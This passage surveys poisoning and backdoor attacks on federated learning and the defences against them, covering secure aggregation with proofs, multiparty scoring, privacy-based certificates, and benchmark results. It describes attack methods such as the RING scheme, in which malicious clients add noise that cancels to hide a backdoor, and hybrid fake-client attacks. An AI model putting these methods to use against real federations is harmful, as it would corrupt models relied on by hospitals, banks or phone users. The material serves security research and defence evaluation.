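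| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B (62) | Mask shared by A and C (17) | Mask shared by B and C (88) | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +62 | +17 | | 82 |
| B | 5 | −62 | | +88 | 31 |
| C | 4 | | −17 | −88 | 99 |

The server adds 82, 31 and 99 and gets 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the sum of the three updates. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. Because the masks are random, each number the server receives could correspond to any update.

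If C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shared with A and B remain in the sum. In real protocols, clients give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

The same secrecy protects a malicious client. If C adds 50 to its update, it sends 49 instead of 99 and the sum becomes 62, but 49 looks no more suspicious to the server than 99. The server cannot take the median of the updates either, since the median of 82, 31 and 99 is unrelated to it.

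### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything else about the number. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) used such proofs to combine secure aggregation with norm bounding, which limits the length of each update. They chose norm bounding because it can be checked on each update separately. Rules that compare updates with one another would need general-purpose secure computation, which they considered far too inefficient.

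In RoFL, each client first commits to its update. For a parameter $w$ and a mask $r$, it sends

$$\left(g^{w} h^{r},\; g^{r}\right)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a power to its exponent. The commitment hides $w$, but the client cannot later claim that it contained a different number. When the server multiplies all the commitments, the exponents add up. It can then remove the combined mask and is left with $g$ raised to the sum of the updates. Finding this exponent is feasible because the sum is small, for instance a 32-bit number.

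The client also proves that each committed number lies in the allowed range. To show that a number is between 0 and 255, for example, it can prove that the number consists of eight binary digits, each 0 or 1. If a proof fails, the server discards that client's update.

Limiting the total length of an update takes more work, because the client must prove that the sum of the squared parameters is within a set bound. The arithmetic is modular, so a large update could appear to have zero length. Modulo 100, for example, a parameter of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0. RoFL therefore requires a range proof for every parameter as well as for the sum of squares.

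### What a size limit lets through

A range or norm check prevents model replacement but not harmful updates of normal size, and a client that trains honestly on false data will usually pass the check.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The clients report these lengths, but false reports from a minority can shift the median only by a limited amount. The limit stopped every attack by one client in a single round. When one client attacked in every round, common backdoors, such as labelling green cars as birds, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

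Norm bounds did not stop backdoors on rare inputs. After 75 rounds, the digit model classified European-style 7s as 1s in half of the test cases. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor for Southwest Airlines planes took 500 rounds to reach the same rate. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no norm bound can prevent such backdoors without also preventing the model from learning rare but genuine examples. Backdoors on common inputs also succeeded more than half the time once the attacker controlled about 27% of each round's clients on digits and 50% on CIFAR-10.

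### The cost of the proofs

A client needed 5.5 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors to prove that 8,192 parameters were each within an eight-bit range. The server needed 0.57 seconds to check the proof, so checking proofs from 1,000 clients would take about ten minutes on one such machine. The hidden update took up 524 kilobytes and the proof another 1,050, together about 48 times the size of the same parameters stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

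Another proof system, Groth16, reduced the proof to 0.2 kilobytes, but generating the proof with the same kind of commitment took ten minutes. Groth16 also requires a setup that everyone has to trust.

These requirements grow in proportion to the size of the model. Lycklama and colleagues' largest network had 818,000 parameters, and the same method would require about nine minutes and 157 megabytes per client per round. They therefore added several shortcuts. For range checks on single parameters, the server can wait until the clients have committed to their updates, then pick a random sample to check. If 1% of a client's parameters are out of range, a sample of 500 misses all of them less than 1% of the time. But if only one of 8,192 is out of range, the sample finds it only 6% of the time. The server can also begin the next round while it checks the last one, and go back if a proof fails.

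### Letting clients check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of checks. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and gives one share to every other client. The clients check the shares under the server's supervision, and no small group of them can reconstruct the update.

This can work even if some of the checkers lie. Suppose the secret is 5 and the client picks the line $5 + 2x$. It gives six other clients the heights at $x = 1$ to $6$, which are 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17. One height reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. If the third client later reports 20 instead of 11, the other five points still lie on one line, and the server recovers 5. EIFFeL uses curves with more bends to tolerate more liars. Fewer than about a third of the clients can be malicious,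 or at most 32 out of 100.

The server removes the updates that fail and adds up the rest. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a protocol that only detects bad input would have to abandon the round, so one malicious client could stop training by cheating in every round. RoFL partly shares this weakness because it discards clients whose range proofs fail but abandons the round if the masks do not add up correctly.

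With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained an MNIST model to the accuracy of an unpoisoned one, taking 2.4 seconds per round. However, every client sends each of the others a share as large as its whole update, and a client's work grows with the number of clients multiplied by the number of malicious ones. If the federation were ten times as large and 10% of clients were still malicious, each client would do about 100 times as much work.

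EIFFeL can enforce any check that uses only one client's update and public numbers, such as comparing the update's direction with a public reference, much as FLTrust does. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) describes a similar scheme, in which the server trains a reference model on clean data and each client proves that its own model is close to the reference in both distance and angle. The client must know the reference to prove this, so a malicious client also knows exactly how far its model can deviate and still pass. Checks of this kind cannot implement Krum or the median, because both depend on other clients' private updates.

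### Scoring updates on other clients' data

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction with secure multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. For example, a client can split the number 7 into 23, 41 and 43, which add up to 7 modulo 100, and send one piece to each of three computers. The computers can add hidden numbers by adding their pieces, but they must exchange messages to multiply.

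Each client in SLVR submits its update and a few of its own examples in this form. The computers then do the following without seeing any intermediate result:

1. They reject updates much longer than the median.
2. They assign each client a random committee of other clients. If the system is designed for $m$ malicious clients, the committee has $2m+1$ members.
3. They measure how much the client's update improves the model's accuracy on each member's examples, discard the highest and lowest scores, and average the rest.
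4. They drop the $m$ clients with the lowest averages and combine the remaining updates that passed the length check.

Choi and colleagues tested SLVR with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and compared it with checks that earlier systems can perform on hidden updates. All the methods did about equally well against simple attacks such as reversed updates. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds when the attacker tailored its updates to the defence.

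| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, relative to the median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Distance from a public reference | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Angle to the previous global update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

SLVR's advantage was small on the two easy datasets and very large on the other two. With 20 malicious clients, it still reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds.

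Using clients' data for validation also lets malicious clients supply false examples. Choi and colleagues included this in the tailored attack by letting each malicious client on a committee set its score directly, to +1 for other malicious clients and −1 for honest ones. They proved that no manipulation of the validation data can help the attacker more.

The attack had little effect because committees rarely have enough malicious members to change the average score. With ten malicious clients, about two of a committee's 21 members are malicious on average. The computers discard the five highest and five lowest scores, so false scores affect the average only if more than five members are malicious. This is expected in about one committee in 200. Even then, one false score of +1 among the 11 remaining scores raises their average by about 0.09, which could get a bad update accepted in that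 round but not regularly.

The tests covered attempts to lower accuracy, not backdoors, which might well pass SLVR's accuracy check.

Choi and colleagues also showed that SLVR can adapt when honest clients' data change. When some clients switched from MNIST to photographed house numbers, checks based on fixed public data or median length rejected their updates, while SLVR learned both kinds of digits. But for this test they turned off SLVR's own length check, which might have rejected the same updates. The adaptation results therefore come from a different version of the system than the attack results.

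The computation is slow. With 20 clients and a ResNet-18 network, the accuracy check took about 58 minutes per round over a simulated internet connection, and the computers exchanged about 11.7 gigabytes in total. At that rate, 500 rounds would take about 20 days. A small network with ten clients needed about two minutes per round. These times come from a single laptop, and much of the work could run in parallel. The tested version also relies on the three computers following the protocol, and a version that tolerates dishonest ones would normally be slower.

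### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits poisoning without requiring the server to judge whether an update is good or bad. In the version relevant here, the server clips each client's contribution to a maximum length and adds noise to the total. This limits one client's influence on the model, much as it limits the effect of one false score in tuning.

Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two federations that differ only in what one client contributes, and let $M$ be the whole training process, including its noise. For any set $A$ of possible models, the guarantee is

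$$P[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

As with $\varepsilon$, a smaller $\delta$ means more privacy. The inequality is meant to hide what a client's data contain, but it applies equally if a malicious client replaces an honest one.

This leads to a certificate, a proof that no attack by a given number of clients can change a prediction. Suppose that, over many training runs without an attack, the model gives the correct label for a certain picture in a share $p_A$ of the runs, and its most common wrong label in a share $p_B$. If we ignore $\delta$, each malicious client can lower the first share by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and raise the second by at most the same factor. The correct label is sure to remain ahead of any wrong one as long as the number of malicious clients satisfies

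$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Take $p_A = 0.90$, $p_B = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

| Malicious clients | Correct label, at least | Wrong label, at most | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | Yes |
| 1 | 55% | 8% | Yes |
| 2 | 33% | 14% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | 22% | No |
| 5 | 7% | 61% | No |

The guarantee weakens exponentially as $\varepsilon$ or the number of attacking clients grows. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 raises the limit from two clients to five, while at $\varepsilon = 5$ the formula does not cover even one. The neglected term also grows, from about 2.6 times $\delta$ for two clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ to about 230 times $\delta$ for ten. An attack by three clients may still fail in practice, since the certificate only gives the worst case.

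Xie, Long and colleagues established guarantees of this kind for federated learning in 2023. An earlier system, CRFL, gets a related certificate against backdoors by clipping the shared model and adding noise to it.

The certificate in the example applies to the most common answer over many training runs. A single released model could still come from a bad run, so an operator who wants the full guarantee would have to train many models and use their most common answer. A certificate that covers two clients protects against a substantial share of a ten-hospital federation but a negligible share of a federation of a million phones. A large federation can tolerate more noise, though, because the noise is spread over a much larger total.

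Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip individual updates, and it cannot rely on malicious clients to clip their own. A length proof like RoFL's could ensure that every update is within the limit, and the server would then add noise to the sum.

### Hiding a backdoor behind privacy noise

In many systems, clients add the noise themselves so that they do not have to trust the server to add it. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this arrangement can help an attacker. In the paper's setting, honest clients clip and add noise at every training step to protect individual examples. Malicious clients can leave the noise out because they control their own software.

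Leaving it out makes the backdoor strong but easier to detect, because the malicious updates are the only ones without noise. Adding it hides the updates but weakens the backdoor. The attack, called RING, avoids this trade-off with noise that cancels, much like the masks in secure aggregation. Each of $m$ malicious clients draws random noise $z_j$, and they subtract the group's average from each draw:

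$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

If three clients draw 4, −1 and 3, they subtract the average, 2, from each number and add the results, 2, −3 and 1, to their updates. Each result looks random, but the three sum to zero, so the server's average contains the backdoor at full strength.

In the main experiments, six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious. The table gives attack success rates on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 5$, where about 10% corresponds to no backdoor. DeepSight, MESAS and FreqFed filter updates for unusual behaviour, statistics and frequency patterns, respectively. In FLShield, clients vote on one another's models.

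| Defence | Malicious clients add normal noise | No noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

RING averaged 90.3% across four image and text datasets and all six defences, compared with 57.5% for normal noise and 51.9% for no noise. In the MNIST test, Multi-Krum accepted 97% of RING's updates but only 42% of the honest ones. This is probably because subtracting the average leaves slightly less noise, which puts the malicious updates closer to all the others. A server could look for this difference, but the attackers could remove it by drawing slightly more noise at the start.

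With weaker noise ($\varepsilon = 10$), RING's success rate fell to between 11% and 14% against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed because there was less noise to hide the attack, although Li and colleagues describe it as effective at any privacy level. It also did badly against MESAS with only two malicious clients, whose noise vectors are exact opposites. When the server picked clients at random, the success rate stayed above 97% with 20% malicious clients, but the attack became weaker and less reliable with 5% because the malicious clients were seldom chosen together.

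When the server added noise to updates that honest clients had already noised, RING's success rate fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy also fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the level of guessing. A federation that used only the server's noise should lose less accuracy.

RING does not contradict the certificates, because the two results rest on different assumptions.

| | Certificate | RING |
|---|---|---|
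| Who adds the noise | The server, or someone else the attacker does not control | Each client, including the malicious ones |
| What the privacy guarantee covers | Everything one client contributes | One training example |
| Malicious clients | Few enough to satisfy the formula | 20% of each round in the main tests |
| Other defences | None needed | Filters that inspect individual updates |

Even if the server added the noise, a certificate would give no useful guarantee against six malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 5$, since the factor $e^{30}$ is about ten trillion. Li and colleagues note that when only the server adds noise, RING has no client noise to imitate. With secure aggregation the attacker would not need RING, because the server could not run the filters it evades.

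### Trusted hardware and whom the client must trust

A third approach is to send the updates to a computer whose operator cannot read them. The trusted execution environments that Google's newer system uses for training could do this. A client would check which program is running before sending the key to its encrypted update. The program could then apply the median, FLTrust or a backdoor filter at close to normal speed and release only the result. Each client would not need to supply a proof.

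This would restore the defences that secure aggregation removes, along with their known weaknesses. The client has to trust the processor's manufacturer and, as with Pelta, assume that nobody can extract secrets through side channels. The hardware can prove which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so someone must also read the code.

None of these designs removes the need for trust. The next table shows what a client relies on to keep its update private.

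| Design | What the client relies on |
|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with RoFL's proofs | Only a limited share of the other clients work with the server, and the keys really belong to the clients |
| EIFFeL | Fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious |
| SLVR | More than half of the computers that process the shares are honest |
| Noise added by the server | The server, unless secure aggregation also hides the updates |
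| Noise added by the client | Its own device, if the noise is strong enough |
| Trusted hardware | The processor's maker and whoever checked the program |

SLVR requires the most trust, because its clients also hand over pieces of their training examples. Ten hospitals could choose three among themselves that are unlikely to conspire and have those three run the computers. This is harder for a phone company. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a second, independent company to do as much computing as the first for a model it has no interest in. Phone users are therefore more likely to get secure aggregation or trusted hardware run by a single company.

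## How large the risk is under deployment conditions

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker controlled between 10% and 45% of the clients. In an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, a quarter of the clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) used this comparison in *Back to the Drawing Board* to argue that researchers had greatly overestimated the danger of untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed the Min-Max attack, and their two co-authors worked at Google.

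### Which attackers are plausible

Shejwalkar and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they can change a client's updates or only its data, whether they see the shared model, and whether they adapt during training. Of the eight combinations, they considered two realistic:

- A data poisoner falsifies the data on some phones once, before training starts, and never sees the model. This does not require breaking into the phone's software, so such an attacker might reach up to 0.1% of clients.
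- A model poisoner breaks into the phones, sees the shared model whenever the server selects one of them, and sends false updates throughout training. This is much harder, so the limit is about 0.01% of clients.

If 0.1% or 0.01% of a billion phones were compromised, that would be 1 million or 100,000 devices. These percentages are estimates from surveys and expert discussions, including a Google workshop in 2020, not counts of compromised devices.

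The estimates are based mainly on what an attack would cost. Buying 100,000 phones at $25 each would take $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to gain full control of every one. Renting infected phones avoids buying them, but the attacker must then hide from anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with so many phones could make money more directly through advertising fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of clients, but could probably control the server too.

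The argument also assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. They think a company with millions of fake clients should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning.

### Simple defences against small numbers of attackers

They tested these attackers on three datasets of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), images (CIFAR-10) and shopping records. The number of clients ranged from 1,000 to 34,000, and the server selected 25 or 50 of them in each round. Against norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the plausible attackers lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. In most tests, this was still true when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer run of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, accuracy fell by less than five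 points under norm bounding and did not fall under the other two rules.

Norm bounding also needs the least computation of the three. With 5,000 clients in a round, it computes the lengths of 5,000 updates, whereas Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates. Some rules also lower accuracy when no clients are malicious. In one such test, on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, but Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%.

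False data were even easier to stop. In the main tests, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an honest one had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the false data to 1,000 times the average client's amount, making 1% of clients malicious had almost no effect on these two datasets, even with plain averaging. An operator could block this attack by capping the number of examples the app uses for training, although an attacker who has broken into the app could ignore the cap.

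### Why the result for plain averaging is weaker

Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging withstands realistic attacks. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

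Losses of nine or ten points are not small. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would already give a competitor an advantage. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST, because a later section puts the loss at about two points from false updates and about five from false data.

A more serious problem is that the study recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. When the server uses plain averaging, a malicious client can multiply its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and according to the study, a single such update stops all further learning. If that update arrives in round 300 of 500, the recorded accuracy is the highest the model reached before then.

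On FEMNIST, the server received 25,000 updates over 500 rounds, so an attacker with 0.01% of clients would send 2.5 on average. In about 92% of runs, at least one malicious update would arrive and ruin the model. An operator who tests and saves every version could go back to the last good one. But a real server may use 5,000 phones in a round, which gives each round a 39% chance of including a malicious one, so the model would usually be ruined within the first few rounds.

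The result for norm bounding does not have this weakness, because the bound caps each malicious client's contribution. Its main limitation is that the experiments cover only untargeted poisoning. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who merely changes labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences.

Backdoors can work with very few malicious clients. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious clients, about 0.01% of the total, planted a backdoor. Neurotoxin got past norm bounding with 0.05% of the updates, but its attacker took part in every attacked round, which would rarely happen if clients were selected at random.

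### Fake clients and compromised clients

Houmansadr returned to the question of cost in *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which notes that poisoning research has split into two groups with different assumptions. One group studies compromised clients, real devices that an attacker has taken over, and usually assumes that less than 1% of clients are compromised. The other studies fake clients and assumes that they make up more than 10%. An attacker creates fake clients with software such as a phone emulator, and one computer can run many emulated phones.

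An attacker who uses fake clients has no real data and so cannot estimate what honest updates look like. In the attack that Mozaffari and colleagues tested, the fake clients push the shared model towards a random, useless one. An attacker who compromises real clients can do more damage by using their data to design updates that pass the server's checks.

Mozaffari and colleagues proposed a hybrid of the two. The attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to a large number of fake clients. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, 1,000 real clients, and 10% of all clients malicious. Accuracy is again the highest reached in any round.

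| Malicious clients | Estimated cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 compromised, 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The hybrid attack was particularly effective against median aggregation. With 20% of clients malicious, fake clients alone lowered accuracy to 32.8%. Adding a single compromised client lowered it to 13.3%, close to the 10.6% reached with 200 compromised clients at a cost of $20,000. That client had no pictures for three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane.

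The prices are rough estimates. For a hypothetical application on traffic cameras or routers, Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that an attacker can buy control of an infected device for $1 and that only one such device in 100 runs the application. Getting 100 compromised clients would therefore take 10,000 purchases and cost $10,000. If half the devices ran the application, the same 100 clients would cost $200, and fake clients would have almost no price advantage. The estimate also leaves out the cost of engineers and the effort of avoiding detection.

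A larger federation also takes more resources to attack. To make up 10% of a federation with ten million real phones, an attacker would need 1.1 million fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Apple's Siri can block this many fake clients, but consider applications built on third-party software more exposed.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, since norm bounding held when at most 1% of clients were malicious and failed when 10% were. Whether norm bounding is enough therefore depends largely on how many clients one person can register, which an operator can test without any machine learning.

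### How often the server selects a malicious client

An attacker also needs the server to select its clients. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise studies in which a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round. They support this criticism with two calculations for a federation in which the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random.

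In the first calculation, an attacker wants a 99% probability of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. Chen and colleagues find that this requires 71 malicious clients among the 100. That figure is correct if the draws are independent, which means the server could pick the same client twice. A real server picks ten different clients, so 69 are enough, but this small correction doesn't change their conclusion.

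The second calculation is more misleading. They put the chance that an attack lasts five rounds in a row at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times running. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them in each round, and the chance of that is

$$1 - \binom{90}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.67$$

The chance that the attacker succeeds in five given consecutive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. The run of five successes can start in any round, and on average the attacker would complete one after about 19 rounds.

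The next table compares this federation with a much larger one and with a group of hospitals that all take part in every round.

| Federation | Malicious clients | Selected per round | At least one malicious in a round | In five given rounds running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 100 clients | 10 | 10 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 phones | 100 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0008% |
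| 10 hospitals | 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues are therefore about right when 0.01% of a million phones are malicious, but wrong when ten of the 100 clients in their example are malicious. Even with a million phones, the attacker would send about 100 malicious updates over 1,000 rounds, though not in consecutive rounds.

Random selection is a bigger obstacle to attacks that need many malicious clients at once. The earlier example of A Little Is Enough used 12 malicious clients among 50. If 10% of a large federation is malicious and the server picks 50 clients at random, at least 12 will be malicious in only about one round in 300.

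### Backdoors with random selection and uneven clients

Chen and colleagues identify three gaps between research and practice: researchers assume attackers that are too powerful, test on clients that are too uniform, and report only whether an attack succeeded in the last round. Their software, TFLlib, is meant to close these gaps. It makes a randomly selected 1% to 10% of clients malicious and gives clients different data, computing power and connections. It also averages the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and records how much the rate varies.

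They tested up to six backdoor attacks on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of records, with 100 clients and plain averaging. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under the conditions they call practical, the results depended heavily on the data:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, a backdoor on rare inputs still worked consistently. DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement had much lower success rates.
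- On shopping records, DBA had a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed.
- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, even attacks that worked well on average could vary greatly in strength from round to round.

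Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk. Their results support this more strongly for tabular data than for images and text. It is also unclear why the results differ between ideal and practical conditions. Chen and colleagues partly credit random selection, but according to their appendix, the two conditions differ only in how uneven the clients' data are. The practical data are not unusually uneven either. They were divided using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing classes unevenly, with a setting of 0.9. Dao and colleagues list three earlier attack studies that used the same value.

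Chen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker would never enlarge an update, because doing so lowers main-task accuracy. Model replacement relies on enlarging updates, so if they applied this rule to it, that may also explain its poor results. They describe untargeted attacks as part of TFLlib but leave out the results of those attacks as incomplete, and they do not list the detailed settings of each attack.

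### Repeating published experiments

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested many published methods under common conditions. For one of them, BackFed, Dao and colleagues first compared the setups of earlier studies. In some, a malicious client attacks once with an enlarged update. In others, one malicious client attacks every few rounds, or all malicious clients attack in every round for a while. The studies also differ in whether they weight clients by dataset size and whether malicious clients share one dataset or have their own. Dao and colleagues found that this last choice has a large effect on both the success and the lifespan of a backdoor. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

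They also found programming errors in the attacks' code. Most of the attacks added the trigger after rescaling the picture for the network, although a real attacker can only change the original picture. The code for Neurotoxin used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it, which probably made the attack look more reliable than it was. An error in the code for another attack, 3DFed, made the DeepSight defence worse at detecting malicious updates.

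A3FL's code allowed pixel values in poisoned images to range from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues say that the correct range is 0 to 1, and that the attack became significantly weaker when they used that range. Their correction is right if the program only scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. But many programs also subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which makes values near −2 and 2 normal. The program's scaling is worth checking before discounting A3FL's published results.

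The attacker in BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, is strong by the standard of Shejwalkar and colleagues. It controls 10% of all clients. In one of the benchmark's datasets, which contains posts by 660,120 users, that is about 66,000 people, while a limit of 0.01% would allow 66. BackFed does avoid other assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker does not know the aggregation rule, the server selects clients at random in the main tests, and each malicious client has its own data.

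*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the other benchmark, FLPoison. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and heterogeneous data and with one or several local training steps per round, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table gives MNIST results averaged over these conditions. The last column covers six backdoor attacks and one attack that changes labels.

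| Server's rule | Accuracy under eight untargeted attacks | Success rate of seven targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 32.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Norm bounding helped considerably against untargeted attacks but hardly at all against targeted ones, so an operator who adopts it because of the 2021 results would still need another defence against backdoors. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on MNIST, though somewhat better on CIFAR-10.

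Simple attacks often did as well as sophisticated ones. On CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences, random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while the more sophisticated A Little Is Enough attack lowered it only to 70.1%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the standard formula for A Little Is Enough produced too small a shift in this case. Their averages also include defences that barely filter updates, which makes crude attacks look more effective. For an operator with a good filter, attacks designed to pass it are the greater concern.

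Heterogeneous data weakened every defence against untargeted attacks. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, and the next best methods reached about 66%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data. All clients in FLPoison take part in every round, so this result applies more directly to hospitals than to phones.

The number of local training steps also affected how much damage attacks did. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, the 2020 attack by Fang and Cao reduced average accuracy to 29.1% when clients took one step per round, but only to 54.8% when they took several, as clients in real systems usually do. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 40% of studies used one step, so those studies may have made untargeted attacks look stronger than they would be in practice.

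### What the software platforms offer

Many operators build on existing software. Chen and colleagues compared 14 platforms, nine from companies and five from universities or similar groups, and found a poisoning defence in only three. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the open-source Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. The comparison lists none for the other 11, which include platforms from Google, Microsoft, Huawei and ByteDance. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow adoption to the complexity of the defences, the computation they take and the extra infrastructure some of them need.

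The risk may be smaller than these numbers suggest. The table lists differential privacy for 12 of the 14 platforms, and a server that applies it to whole updates also bounds their norms, even if the platform describes this only as a privacy feature. The table also draws on papers and software pages from 2017 to 2023, and some platforms may have added defences since.

However, the defences on offer are not the best ones. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, Krum lost almost half its accuracy on heterogeneous data even without an attacker. Four of the nine company platforms also support secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that Krum and Bulyan need to compare.

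### Few institutions and attackers who need one success

Random selection and the cost of taking over phones do not protect a federation of ten hospitals. One dishonest hospital makes up 10% of the clients, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume would send false updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that federations of banks or hospitals are safe because the members sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software, and risk prosecution if they cheat. They add that an outside attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems for the whole of training, which is harder than stealing data once. They therefore did not test false updates in this setting. They did test false data from customers in a federation of 50 institutions. It had no effect, even with plain averaging, whether the dishonest customers were spread over all the institutions or concentrated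 in a few.

The argument that contracts deter poisoning is plausible but hard to check. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves mention competing banks as an example of clients that do not trust one another, and a bank may want a competitor to have a worse fraud detector, a motive that a phone owner lacks. A contract deters only members who expect to be caught, and poisoning by one member may look like unusual data. In a federation of this size, auditing each member's data and software is practical and would make the threat of punishment more credible.

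The risk also depends on how often an attack has to work. Chen and colleagues treat a backdoor that comes and goes as a weak attack, and average its success over many rounds. Suppose a backdoor works perfectly in one of every five versions of the model and not at all in the others. Its average success rate is 20%, the same as if it worked on a fifth of inputs in every version. If the operator releases one version a month and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one release in a year contains the working backdoor is $1 - 0.8^{12}$, or about 93%. One such release could be enough for an attacker who wants to get a single fraudulent payment past a bank's detector. The attacker would still have to find that release, but can do so by trying the trigger on each one.

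Shejwalkar and colleagues base their estimate on expert opinion, and Mozaffari and colleagues base theirs on an assumed price. Neither estimate draws on recorded attacks, and both groups tested their attacks in simulated federations. Chen and colleagues advise operators to run their own tests with their real number of clients, selection method and types of data. They also recommend watching for sudden changes in accuracy between rounds, which many of the attacks they tested caused before training ended.
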